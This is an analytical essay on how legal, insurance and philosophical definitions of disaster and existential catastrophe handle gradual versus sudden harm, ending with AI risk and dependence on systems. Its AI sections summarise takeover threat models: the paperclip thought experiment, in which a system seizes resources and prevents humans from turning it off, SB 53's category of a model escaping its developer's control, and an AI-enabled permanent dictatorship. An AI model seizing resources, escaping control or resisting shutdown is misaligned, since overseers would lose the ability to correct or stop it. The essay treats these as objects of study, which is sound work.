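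An official definition of disaster turns harm, which varies by degree, into a yes or a no, as the lake graph does with temperature. The answer depends on where the threshold is set and, often, on what counts as a single case.

### Drought and famine in a database of events

EM-DAT, the international disaster database, holds more than 27,000 records going back to 1900. Under its *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if at least ten people die or go missing, if at least 100 are injured, homeless or otherwise affected, or if there is an emergency declaration or a call for international help. A harm can therefore enter the database because people recognised it as an emergency, even if it meets neither numerical threshold.

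The thresholds apply to each disaster separately. A bus crash that kills ten people qualifies, and the database has almost 3,000 records of road disasters. But road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, mostly one or two at a time, so nearly all of these deaths are missing from the database.

EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* describes a disaster as a "situation or event" that overwhelms local capacity. A situation may not start on a particular day, so the database requires only a start year. According to its documentation (EM-DAT, 2023), staff can leave the month and day blank for a drought, which may develop over several years and has no precise beginning. They can also leave the end date blank.

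This compromise works fairly well. The database's archive for 1900 to 2024 has 796 records of drought and about 6,000 of floods. One drought may last for years and affect most of a country, so the higher count for floods does not mean that they did more harm.

Classifying disasters by the hazard that triggered them works less well for famine. When EM-DAT adopted this rule, it moved most famines into the drought category. Staff can still add "famine" as a secondary label because it is more informative than "drought". But someone who counts disasters by their main type will see only the drought, not the war or bad government that may have turned it into a famine.

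*What makes an epidemic a disaster* reports that the database covers epidemics inconsistently because there is no agreed standard for which outbreaks to include. The experts surveyed for the study thought that epidemics should count as disasters, and suggested looking at how badly an outbreak disrupts society, especially hospitals.

The slow part of a sudden disaster can also go unreported. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* notes that the database's sources usually report deaths during a flood, but less often report later deaths from diseases that spread because of poor sanitation. Sometimes more people die later than in the flood itself.

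### The refusal of a disaster declaration for Flint

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began to take its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. Officials did not add the chemicals that keep water from corroding pipes, and lead from old pipes got into the water supply of about 100,000 people. Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell. In October a General Motors engine plant stopped using it because it was rusting the parts. State officials kept telling people the water was safe. In September 2015 the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha showed that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled since the switch.

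In January 2016 Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, asked President Obama to declare a major disaster, but Obama declared an emergency. An emergency declaration normally limits federal aid to $5 million, unless the president reports to Congress that more is needed, while a major disaster declaration gives access to many more kinds of help.

The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. The Federal Emergency Management Agency replied that Flint's contamination was none of these. Snyder appealed, arguing that the contamination was like a flood because the water had damaged the city's pipes over a long time in ways that were hard to detect. The agency rejected the appeal.

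Flint had difficulty qualifying as a major disaster because people had caused the harm, although the case is often taken as proof that the law ignores slow disasters. The Act's list of natural catastrophes includes drought, which is slow, but the only man-made disasters that clearly qualify are fires, floods and explosions. When a chemical leak suddenly contaminated the tap water of about 300,000 people in West Virginia in January 2014, Obama also declared only an emergency. Fires, floods and explosions are nearly always sudden, so the Act leaves almost no room for a man-made disaster that builds up slowly.

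Congress approved money for Flint's pipes through a separate law, but not until December 2016. Slow harms can get help without being officially labelled disasters, but someone has to argue for each one from the beginning.

### COVID-19 as "one catastrophe"

Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, against disasters that make too many customers claim at once. Covéa had insured British nurseries against losing income if they had to close. When the government closed them in March 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, the nurseries claimed from Covéa, and Covéa claimed from its reinsurer, UnipolSai. English courts heard their dispute together with a similar one between Markel and General Reinsurance.

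The contracts covered losses that arose from "one catastrophe". Suppose that 1,000 nurseries each lose £30,000, and the reinsurer pays any losses above £10 million for each catastrophe. If the closures are one catastrophe, the losses total £30 million and the reinsurer owes £20 million. If they are 1,000 separate losses, none reaches £10 million and the reinsurer owes nothing.

In February 2024, Mr Justice Foxton ruled in the High Court that a catastrophe, in contracts like these, has to be a coherent happening that people can identify. It should be possible to say, at least broadly, when it began and ended, and it will normally involve a large change for the worse. The outbreak of COVID-19 in Britain met this test. He rejected the reinsurers' argument that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent and able to cause physical damage, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision later that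 year.

Foxton's test is looser than Posner's definition because it does not require a catastrophe to be sudden, though the catastrophe must still contrast with what came before. Antibiotic resistance would probably fail the test, since nobody can say even roughly when it began. The judgments are also about the wording of particular contracts, so a reinsurer that wants to cover only sudden events can write that into its next contract.

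The other dispute was about the hours clause, which reinsurance contracts of this type usually include to stop an insurer from adding together losses from a whole season of storms. The limit is often 72 hours for a windstorm or an earthquake and 168 hours, or one week, for most other causes. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts. In these cases the limit was 168 hours, but most nurseries in England had to stay closed to most children until June.

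The reinsurers wanted to count only the income lost during the 168 hours (one week). The courts decided that each nursery suffered its loss when it had to close, so if it closed within that week, the income it lost afterwards counted as well. For a nursery that lost £500 a day for 70 days, the loss counted would be £35,000 rather than £3,500.

The courts thus dated a long harm from its beginning, which they could do because a government decision had closed nurseries across the country at the same time. The approach would not help with a leak like the one at Guadalupe, which had no comparable starting point.

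### Catastrophic risk in AI law

Lawmakers writing AI rules also have to specify how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic and whether it has to happen all at once. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident".

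The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI a month later. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which supplies the main definition.

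| Law | Term | Size of the harm | One incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage | Not in the definition |
| European Union, AI Act | Systemic risk | No number; a significant effect on the EU market, including through harm to health, safety, rights or society | No |

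New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments follow California's definition closely, so New York seems to have adopted its single-incident requirement too.

SB 53 does not define "single incident". Suppose a model, acting without human oversight, steals $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over a year. The total of $1.2 billion is above the limit if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft is far below it if they count separately. Courts already struggle with this question in insurance. The drafters could have avoided some of the doubt by expressly including a series of events, as an earlier Californian bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, did for damage from cyberattacks.

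The European definition can include gradual harm. In the code of practice, how quickly a risk could materialise is only one of several features that can make it more serious, along with how hard the harm would be to reverse. But the code's reporting rules apply to "serious incidents", so a company might describe a gradual harm in its risk assessment and never have to report it, because no distinct incident occurs.

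Harm outside these definitions may still be illegal under ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection. SB 53 had the narrower purpose of making a few companies prepare for the worst accidents and attacks. Limiting the definition to a single incident is reasonable for that purpose, but the definition is not a complete list of the ways AI could do catastrophic harm.

### The case for event tests and what they leave out

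Event tests make decisions quicker and more predictable. Obama could answer Snyder within days because the Stafford Act has a short list of qualifying events, and nobody had to measure how much Flint had suffered. A reinsurer has to set a price in advance. It can do this for storms because it has records of how many occur each year and how much damage they do, but it has no comparable record for a harm with no agreed beginning.

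It is also easier to find out who caused a single incident than who caused a gradual harm. Investigators can trace an explosion to a particular factory far more easily than an illness in Curtis Bay. Similarly, a developer can test whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent, but would find it much harder to estimate the model's share of a slow rise in fraud to which many companies' models contribute.

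Another reason is that a disaster fund must have enough money in it when a hurricane arrives. If every neglected water system qualified, the fund could be empty by then, and officials would have to choose among thousands of towns with old pipes. A government can reasonably pay for those pipes from its ordinary budget.

If only a single event can count as a catastrophe, harm can grow very large without ever qualifying. Had a law required action only after a spill of 10,000 gallons in one incident, the Guadalupe field, at 600 to 1,400 gallons a day, could have leaked indefinitely without triggering it. The people whose harm goes unrecognised are also often those with the least influence over ordinary budgets, as in Nixon's examples of slow violence. Delaying recognition also makes the eventual repair more expensive, because harm gets harder to repair as it accumulates.

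A law could avoid some of this problem by counting everything a company spills in a year. The Guadalupe field would then have passed 10,000 gallons within three weeks. This rule would be as clear as a limit on single incidents, and since one company ran the field, there would have been no doubt about who was responsible.

When many companies contribute to a harm, a law can make them share the cost. Black lung is a disease that coal miners get from breathing dust for years, and no single day's work causes it. Congress created benefits for disabled miners in 1969. If a miner with the disease has worked in coal mines for at least ten years, the law presumes that mining caused it unless someone shows otherwise, and the miner does not have to prove which mine was responsible. Since 1978 a tax on coal has helped pay for the benefits when no particular mining company can be held responsible.

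The black lung programme has been expensive, and its fund has gone deeply into debt, but it shows that a government can pay for accumulated harm without pretending it happened on one day. Miners had been dying of black lung for generations, but it took an explosion to get the law passed. The explosion, at a mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men in November 1968, and Congress acted thirteen months later.

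## Existential catastrophe: a single event or a gradual loss

Philosophers who write about existential catastrophe study a loss that has not happened, most of which would be good lives that nobody ever gets to live. Several of them describe such a catastrophe as an event. That description fits an asteroid strike well, but it is awkward for a future that people lose gradually.

### Bangs and whimpers

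In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide that wipes out a people is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would either destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, calls this bar unnecessarily high because it puts planet-wide suffering in a lower category if humanity survives.

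Nothing in the definition requires the loss to be quick. Pace comes in only when Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes:

- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus.
- Crunches: people survive but never develop much further, for example because civilisation collapses after using up the coal and oil that are easy to reach.
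- Shrieks: a far more advanced civilisation arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable. A repressive world government might cause this.
- Whimpers: an advanced civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until almost everything people value has gone.

One of Bostrom's whimpers is a race to colonise space. Colonists who put all their resources into sending out more probes spread faster than those who keep some for art or friendship, so after a very long time only the first kind remain. Another is conquest by aliens, which he calls a whimper only because a civilisation spread over several galaxies would take a long time to destroy. Whether a catastrophe is a whimper therefore depends on how long the loss lasts, not on what causes it.

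Bostrom thought preventing a whimper could still be urgent. This kind of competition may be impossible to stop once it begins, and choices people make fairly soon may decide whether it does. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone loses anything. His reworded definition in *Existential Risk* (2013) again didn't require a catastrophe to happen quickly.

### Losing expected value

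Bostrom's definition is hard to apply to a loss that is probably permanent, such as a totalitarian regime taking over the world and leaving humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, pointed out that it is strange either to call this an existential catastrophe or to deny that it is one. People have the same reasons to avoid this regime as to avoid any existential catastrophe, so denying it seems wrong. But if people do escape, the loss was not permanent.

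Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a regime takes over, and that a flourishing future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth nothing. If the chance of flourishing was 80% before the takeover and is 5% afterwards, expected value falls from 80 to 5. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later get lucky and escape.

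If the regime then closes the last way out, expected value falls from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it removes most of the remaining expected value. An escape would instead be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys possible definitions, taking it as relatively clear from the outset that an existential catastrophe is a type of possible event. Her preferred definition is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, but it also requires the loss to be permanent. She suggests that a "large fraction" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

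Greaves also considers a rule that only the harm within an event determines whether it is a catastrophe. The rule is plausible for the 2004 tsunami, because the deaths are part of what people mean by "the tsunami". It fails for a permanent world dictatorship, where nearly all of the loss falls on people born long after the takeover. Even a sudden existential catastrophe is slow in this respect, because the takeover might last an afternoon but the harm continues for as long as humanity would otherwise have flourished.

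The event itself can have stages too. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) ask how any extinction risk starts causing damage, how it grows to a global scale, and how it reaches everyone. People have a chance to stop it at each stage, so a plague that killed everybody would have got past three defences.

### What Ord means by "decisive"

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That destruction could be gradual, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as saying that he means catastrophe in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh reads this remark as a statement of the conventional view that existential catastrophes are sudden and cataclysmic.

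"Decisive" can also mean settling the outcome. A chess player may make the decisive mistake on move 20, without either player noticing at the time, and lose on move 60.

Ord's treatment of climate change supports this second meaning. Michael Aird collects the relevant passages in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. Ord's main worry about the climate is that people alive now might make a disaster after this century almost inevitable. If they did, he says, the present could still count as the time of the existential catastrophe. His estimate of the risk over the next 100 years includes delayed catastrophes whose point of no return falls within that period.

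Ord also thinks that an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential is far greater than what it has achieved so far. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at first, but the choice may already have made a very bad outcome certain. Such a decision need not be violent or even noticeable, so Kasirzadeh is probably wrong to treat "decisive" as a synonym for "abrupt".

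Kasirzadeh is right, though, that Ord requires a single event, and this fits climate change less easily than he suggests. In a passage she also quotes, he describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. No single tonne of carbon dioxide decides the outcome, so the event has to be the moment when total emissions pass a point of no return, and there may be no such moment.

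### A hundred small losses

If humanity's prospects got worse in 100 steps, and each step permanently removed 3% of the remaining expected value, about 4.8% (0.97^100) of the original expected value would be left. Each step might be one more country in which people lose the power to replace their government.

Losing 95% of the value of the future is as bad as many of the standard examples of existential catastrophe, yet no single step comes near Greaves's 50% or 90%. Each step removes 3% of the remaining value, so the last one removes only about 0.15% of the original value. Half of the original value is gone after 23 steps and 90% after 76, but the 23rd and 76th steps remove the same proportion as every other step.

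Aird recommends calling a catastrophe existential only if it destroys the vast majority of humanity's potential. Anything smaller is a "non-existential trajectory change", which he stresses may still be important. Someone who applied these terms to each of the 100 steps separately would classify them all as non-existential and miss the existential catastrophe they add up to.

A person who compares options by expected value does not need the label "existential catastrophe", because preventing one step of a gradual loss preserves 3% of the remaining value whatever the step is called. The label still matters because it influences which dangers researchers study and which they leave to others. There are at least three ways to repair the definition.

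### Counting the whole sequence as one event

People could count the 100 steps as one event, as they do with the battles of the First World War. That event would remove 95% of expected value, so it would easily qualify as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves does not discuss compound events, but one of the definitions in her section on expected value makes room for them. It compares the objective chances at two times, and a slightly simplified version is:

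E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − E₀)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the expected values at the earlier and later times, E₀ is the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and α is the large fraction. If the inequality holds, an existential catastrophe has occurred between the two times. With E₁ = 100, E₂ = 4.8, E₀ = 0 and α = 0.5, the inequality holds because 95.2 is more than 50. Greaves sets no limit on how far apart the two times may be, so the loss over the whole century counts as an existential catastrophe even though the loss in a single step does not.

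Her preferred definition is instead based on how far expected value, given the evidence available at a given time, would fall if a particular event happened. "All 100 steps occur" would meet this definition if it counts as an event. She thinks it natural, though not obligatory, to be fairly selective about what counts. For example, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not. A long decline lies somewhere between these, since things happen during it, but nobody could point to the moment when the decline itself happened.

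It is hard to say what makes separate steps part of one catastrophe. Without some limit, anyone could add a plague in one century to a badly written constitution in another and call the total a catastrophe, which is the kind of combination Ord's remark excludes. A natural limit would be to require that each step make the next more likely, but the steps in the example can be only loosely connected in this way, because expected value already takes later steps into account. If the first step made the other 99 very likely, it would remove far more than 3% by itself and would be a single decisive event.

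The number of catastrophes also becomes arbitrary because it depends on where someone chooses to divide the sequence, just as an insurer's bill can depend on how a court counts occurrences. At the 50% level, any 23 consecutive steps are enough for a catastrophe, so the sequence can be counted as four catastrophes with eight steps left over, or as one large catastrophe. Counting four isn't absurd, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the takeover and the closing of the last escape route as two.

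### Dating the catastrophe at the point of no return

Ord dates a slow climate catastrophe by its point of no return. This gives forecasters a date to estimate and governments a deadline for acting. The method also fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. They date the catastrophe to the start of the regime because most of the damage is done before the eruption.

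The 100 steps may have no such point. After 50 of them, about 22% of the original expected value is left, and people might still prevent the next 50. Someone could say the catastrophe happens when 90% is gone, which is at the 76th step, but nothing except that threshold distinguishes the 76th step from the others.

Greaves shows that a strict reading of "no return" would be useless. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, then even a world dictatorship with a 99% chance of lasting until extinction would leave humanity's potential intact, because the best future would still be possible. To count this dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, as she thinks people should, they have to consider how likely the good futures are, which means returning to expected value.

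The catastrophe is even harder to date if people foresee the decline. If everyone had known at the start that all 100 steps would happen, the expected value would already have been low, and no step would have reduced it. The loss would have come earlier, when the decline became certain. If the decline had always been certain, the expected value would always have been low, and there would be no drop to identify as the catastrophe.

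But people can be certain that a loss will happen while they are still able to prevent it. Suppose a town could repair its sea wall at any time in the next 30 years, but everybody correctly believes the council never will. The town's expected value is already low, but its point of no return is 30 years away, because a repair would work until then.

Ord considered a definition that would respect this difference, on which humanity's potential is its expected value if it follows the best possible course of action. The town would then keep its potential until the last year in which it could repair the wall. Greaves rejects this definition, arguing that people fear outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to act well. Her objection is convincing for someone estimating the danger, but the later date is more useful to a council deciding whether to repair the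 wall, because a repair is still worth making until then.

### When a slow decline can come as a surprise

People usually have partial foresight, which limits how the 100 steps could happen. A sensible forecaster lowers an estimate as soon as there is reason to, so the estimate should not fall predictably. Each 3% fall must have come from new information, so something better could have happened instead.

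If a 3% rise had been equally likely each time, the chance of 100 falls in a row would be less than one in 10^30. Such a long decline would be a good reason to suspect the forecaster of bias.

The decline is much more likely if each step is a missed chance of rescue. Suppose expected value starts at half the value of the best possible future. At every step, people have a small chance of solving the problem for good, which would raise expected value to the maximum. If they fail, expected value falls by 3%. The forecaster's estimates are consistent only if the chance of rescue is about 2.9% at the first step and smaller at each later one. The chance that people miss all 100 opportunities is then about 51%. A careful forecaster could therefore see nearly all of the expected value disappear without any step looking like a disaster.

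Evidence can also arrive after the loss. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent with the help of advanced AI. People outside the inner circle reasonably hope to overthrow it. If they later discover the truth, they will expect a much worse future, but the discovery itself will have done no damage. She therefore considers what an event would cause rather than what people would learn from it.

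This raises what Greaves calls the problem of old catastrophes. If a dictatorship became permanent in 2010 and everyone has known it since, people's evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover. Supposing that it happened therefore changes nothing, so it seems not to have been a catastrophe. One of her answers is to judge an event by the evidence people had before it occurred. This is simple for a takeover in 2010, but for a gradual decline, someone would first have to say when it began, which is the difficulty that counting the sequence as one event was meant to avoid.

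### Dropping the event condition

Aird asks whether an existential catastrophe has to be an event. He notes that most discussions concern nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI systems that turn against their makers, all of which have a fairly clear start and end. He thinks the term should also cover slow catastrophes and ones that nobody recognises. One of Ord's examples is a world where people never notice some serious injustice and so keep committing it. Aird also cites a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which the world goes wrong but people never reach a point where they agree that it has.

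If the definition did not require an event, an existential catastrophe would be the permanent loss of most of humanity's expected value, over any length of time. The 100 steps would then qualify whether or not they form a single event. Forecasters could still attach probabilities to dates, for instance by estimating the chance that by 2100 the expected value of the future will be less than a tenth of what it is today.

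The change probably stretches the word "catastrophe" a long way from ordinary speech. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider lifeless planets where life might have arisen but never did, so the chance of something valuable dwindled for billions of years. They find it much more natural to call this a failure to achieve a eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. But a dwindling chance also destroys the future in the case of the missed rescues, so a definition that includes that case will probably have to include the lifeless planets too.

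That drawback seems smaller than those of the alternatives. Grouping the steps into one event requires an arbitrary choice about where the event begins and ends, and the point of no return may not exist. If it does exist, people can still report it alongside the total loss, because it determines how long they have to act, which is a separate question.

### Two routes to an AI catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the contrast between sudden and gradual catastrophes to artificial intelligence. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems people rely on, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

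Her model of the decisive route is Bostrom's old thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system seizes computing power and materials because they would help it do this, and each gain makes it better at getting more of them. Eventually it takes resources that people need to live, and it prevents them from turning it off. The harm comes from a single source that can reach almost every part of the economy, and nothing is strong enough to stop it.

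On the accumulative route, many AI systems each disrupt only some parts of society. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance in one can make another more fragile. For example, lost jobs and faked news reports can weaken trust in a government, making it harder for the government to respond to the next shock. As these effects accumulate, each new disruption becomes more likely to add to the others than to prompt a correction.

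Kasirzadeh aims partly to connect two groups of researchers who often fail to engage with each other's arguments. One studies existential risk from AI, and the other studies what they call ethical or social risks, such as discrimination, surveillance and false information. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of today's systems, were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of these social harms are the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

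### The scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. The story is called "perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for the accumulated harms of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

AI has automated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs with separate technology and competing digital currencies. People can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Governments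 watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Hospitals and communications fail in the blackouts, financial markets collapse, and riots begin. People who have learned to distrust all news cannot agree on what is happening, and governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility.

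Although Kasirzadeh presents this as the gradual alternative, the story ends with a trigger and a collapse. Only the build-up is slow. This becomes clearer when the scenario stands beside other cases:

| Case | Build-up | Trigger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip system | Development of the system | The system begins to seize resources | Fast |
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario | More than a decade of smaller harms | Cyberattack on power grids | Fast at first, then lasting |
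| Ord's climate case | Decades of emissions | None needed | Slow |
| 100 small steps | Cannot be separated from the loss | None | Slow |

Her scenario resembles Turner's account of Aberfan, where errors accumulated for years before the tip slid. It is much less like one of Bostrom's whimpers or what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over society.

It also fits the event-based definitions quite well. Suppose the future is worth 100 without a collapse and nothing after one, and ten years of accumulating harm raise the chance of collapse from zero to 50%. Expected value falls by 5 points a year, and each year removes less than a tenth of what was left. If the cyberattack then raises the chance to 95%, expected value drops from 50 to 5 within days. The cyberattack is an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, and a fairly sudden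 one, even though half of the original expected value had already been lost.

Kasirzadeh's contrast is therefore mainly about causes. A government preparing for a rogue superintelligence would watch the few companies able to build one, and she recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons. To prevent the events of 2040, regulators in many fields would have to share what they know about harms that look minor on their own. This difference matters whether or not the loss itself is gradual.

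### Thresholds, recoveries and probabilities

The accumulative hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but Kasirzadeh leaves estimating their values to other work. She suggests that researchers could find them by combining risk assessments, historical trends, expert opinion and constant monitoring. Until someone does, the hypothesis is very hard to test, because it fits whether society collapses or survives another decade of AI harms. Survival would show only that society had not yet reached the threshold. Sussmann and Zahler made much the same criticism of the catastrophe-theory model of war.

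She anticipates the objection that the model is too complex to be useful, and replies that its complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too. This is a good reason to study how harms interact, but it does not show that monitors could recognise a dangerous level in time. Even ecologists measuring a single lake often fail to do so.

Societies also repair damage. After a cyberattack, engineers fix the weakness, and after a market crash, regulators change the rules. Kasirzadeh allows for this by drawing the accumulative path as a zigzag, in which local recoveries interrupt a general rise in fragility. But the general rise is an assumption of the drawing. Fragility rises only if harm accumulates faster than people repair it, and each successful recovery is some evidence that they can keep up.

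She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local problem can disrupt economies everywhere. Both points are true, but the pandemic did not destroy civilisation, and countries used the same connections to share vaccines and scientific results. Tight connections might spread a collapse, but it would last only if something like hysteresis kept the survivors from rebuilding after the original causes had gone. Bostrom suggested one such obstacle, the exhaustion of easily mined resources, although he judged a permanent setback of this kind much less likely than a bang.

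Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and she hopes computer simulations will provide better evidence. The detail of the 2040 story shouldn't make anyone more confident in it, since each added detail makes that exact story less likely. Bostrom warned that people overrate scenarios that make a good story, and his warning also applies to the paperclip system. But the accumulative hypothesis is more probable than this one example of it, because many other combinations of harms could weaken society.

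### Many small decisions

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In one, technical limits stop anyone from building systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh replies that such limits would not remove accumulative risk, which can come from the widespread use of less powerful systems.

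Vredenburgh describes a decisive risk as one that comes from agents with central control over the means of destruction, such as the leaders of a nuclear power. This is another meaning of "decisive", and it doesn't depend on speed, since a government with central control could ruin the future slowly and thousands of independent traders can cause a crash in a morning.

Her model for accumulative risk is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. For a long time this did no visible harm, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The small failures that might have alarmed regulators did not spread, so the rules stayed loose until the whole system was fragile.

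In another of the survival stories, people ban dangerous AI after a serious accident frightens them. Vredenburgh thinks this could work against a decisive risk, but the banks show why it may fail against an accumulative one. A society that still absorbs shocks well may have no frightening accident until it is close to collapse. She recommends regular tests of how much strain a society could take, like the stress tests that central banks have used since the financial crisis, though nobody yet knows how to run one on a whole society.

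Vredenburgh also explains why caution may not help. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, she argues that what the principle rules out depends on how many choices people consider at once. If each of 100 decisions to deploy an AI system carries an independent 0.5% chance of disaster, a regulator who looks at one decision sees a small risk and perhaps a large benefit, but the chance of at least one disaster across all 100 is about 39%.

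The same problem arises with the 100 steps, where each loss is too small to count as existential. Vredenburgh notes that it can also arise with sudden catastrophes, because each slightly more advanced system may add a little to the chance of a single fatal event. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting a limit on the total risk and counting the risk from each decision toward it. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians would look that far ahead, given their record on climate change. They would also need to estimate the risk of each system, which is hard even for one.

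## Risks that grow with dependence

In Vredenburgh's example of 100 decisions, each new AI system carries its own chance of disaster. But the danger of adopting a system can also depend on how many people already use it and what they have given up since adopting it. A day-long power cut does little harm in a village where every house has a wood stove, but much more once the villagers have switched to electric heating and blocked up their chimneys.

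Dependence is reliance on a system whose loss would do serious harm because alternatives have shrunk or vanished. The villagers with stoves use electricity, but they don't depend on it for heat. In the Pressure and Release model, vulnerability comes from problems such as poverty and bad government, but people usually become dependent on something because it works well.

### How dependence builds up

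Suppose a hospital buys a computer system for prescribing drugs. At first the nurses use it alongside paper charts. The system catches dangerous doses, and staff no longer have to read doctors' handwriting, so more wards adopt it. After a few years the hospital stops printing charts. New nurses never learn to work from them, and older nurses forget how. The pharmacy, which used to keep two weeks of stock, now orders daily because the system predicts what each ward will need. A failure that would have been a nuisance in the first year could stop treatment across the hospital by the tenth.

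Leaving also gets harder. In the first year, the hospital could have gone back to paper in an afternoon. In the tenth year, it would have to print charts, retrain hundreds of people and rebuild the pharmacy's stock while still treating patients. This is a kind of hysteresis, since undoing the change takes much more effort than making it did. The supplier knows this and can raise its prices.

People lose their backup skills faster when a system is reliable. If a hospital's computer system crashed every week, its nurses would stay good at using paper. If it crashes once in ten years, hardly anyone will remember what to do. Making a system fail less often may therefore make each failure worse.

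Dependence can still be worth the risk. Almost everyone in a modern city depends on piped water, and going back to wells would make many of them ill. Dependence is a problem when the possible loss outgrows the benefit, which people can easily miss if they only consider the next step.

### Why each step can seem worth taking

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) described a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

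The man can find out how every setting feels, because the rules let him try them all each week before he decides. But his preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another." Someone on a diet, for example, can truthfully say of each biscuit that it won't make a difference.

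Some philosophers doubt that the case is possible as Quinn describes it. If each setting felt exactly like the next, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000. So some settings must hurt slightly more than the one before, even if the man cannot tell when he compares the two. He might do better to compare each setting with 0.

Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a stopping point in advance, such as 300, and keep to it. When he gets there, moving to 301 will look as attractive as every earlier step did. If a critic asks why he should refuse something he prefers, he can reply that the same argument would take him past 301 and every later setting, and he already knows he does not want to end up at 1,000.

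The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* describes several situations in which a series of decisions can serve a person's larger concerns very badly. Dependence can have this result even when everyone's preferences are consistent, because a step may harm people other than those who take it.

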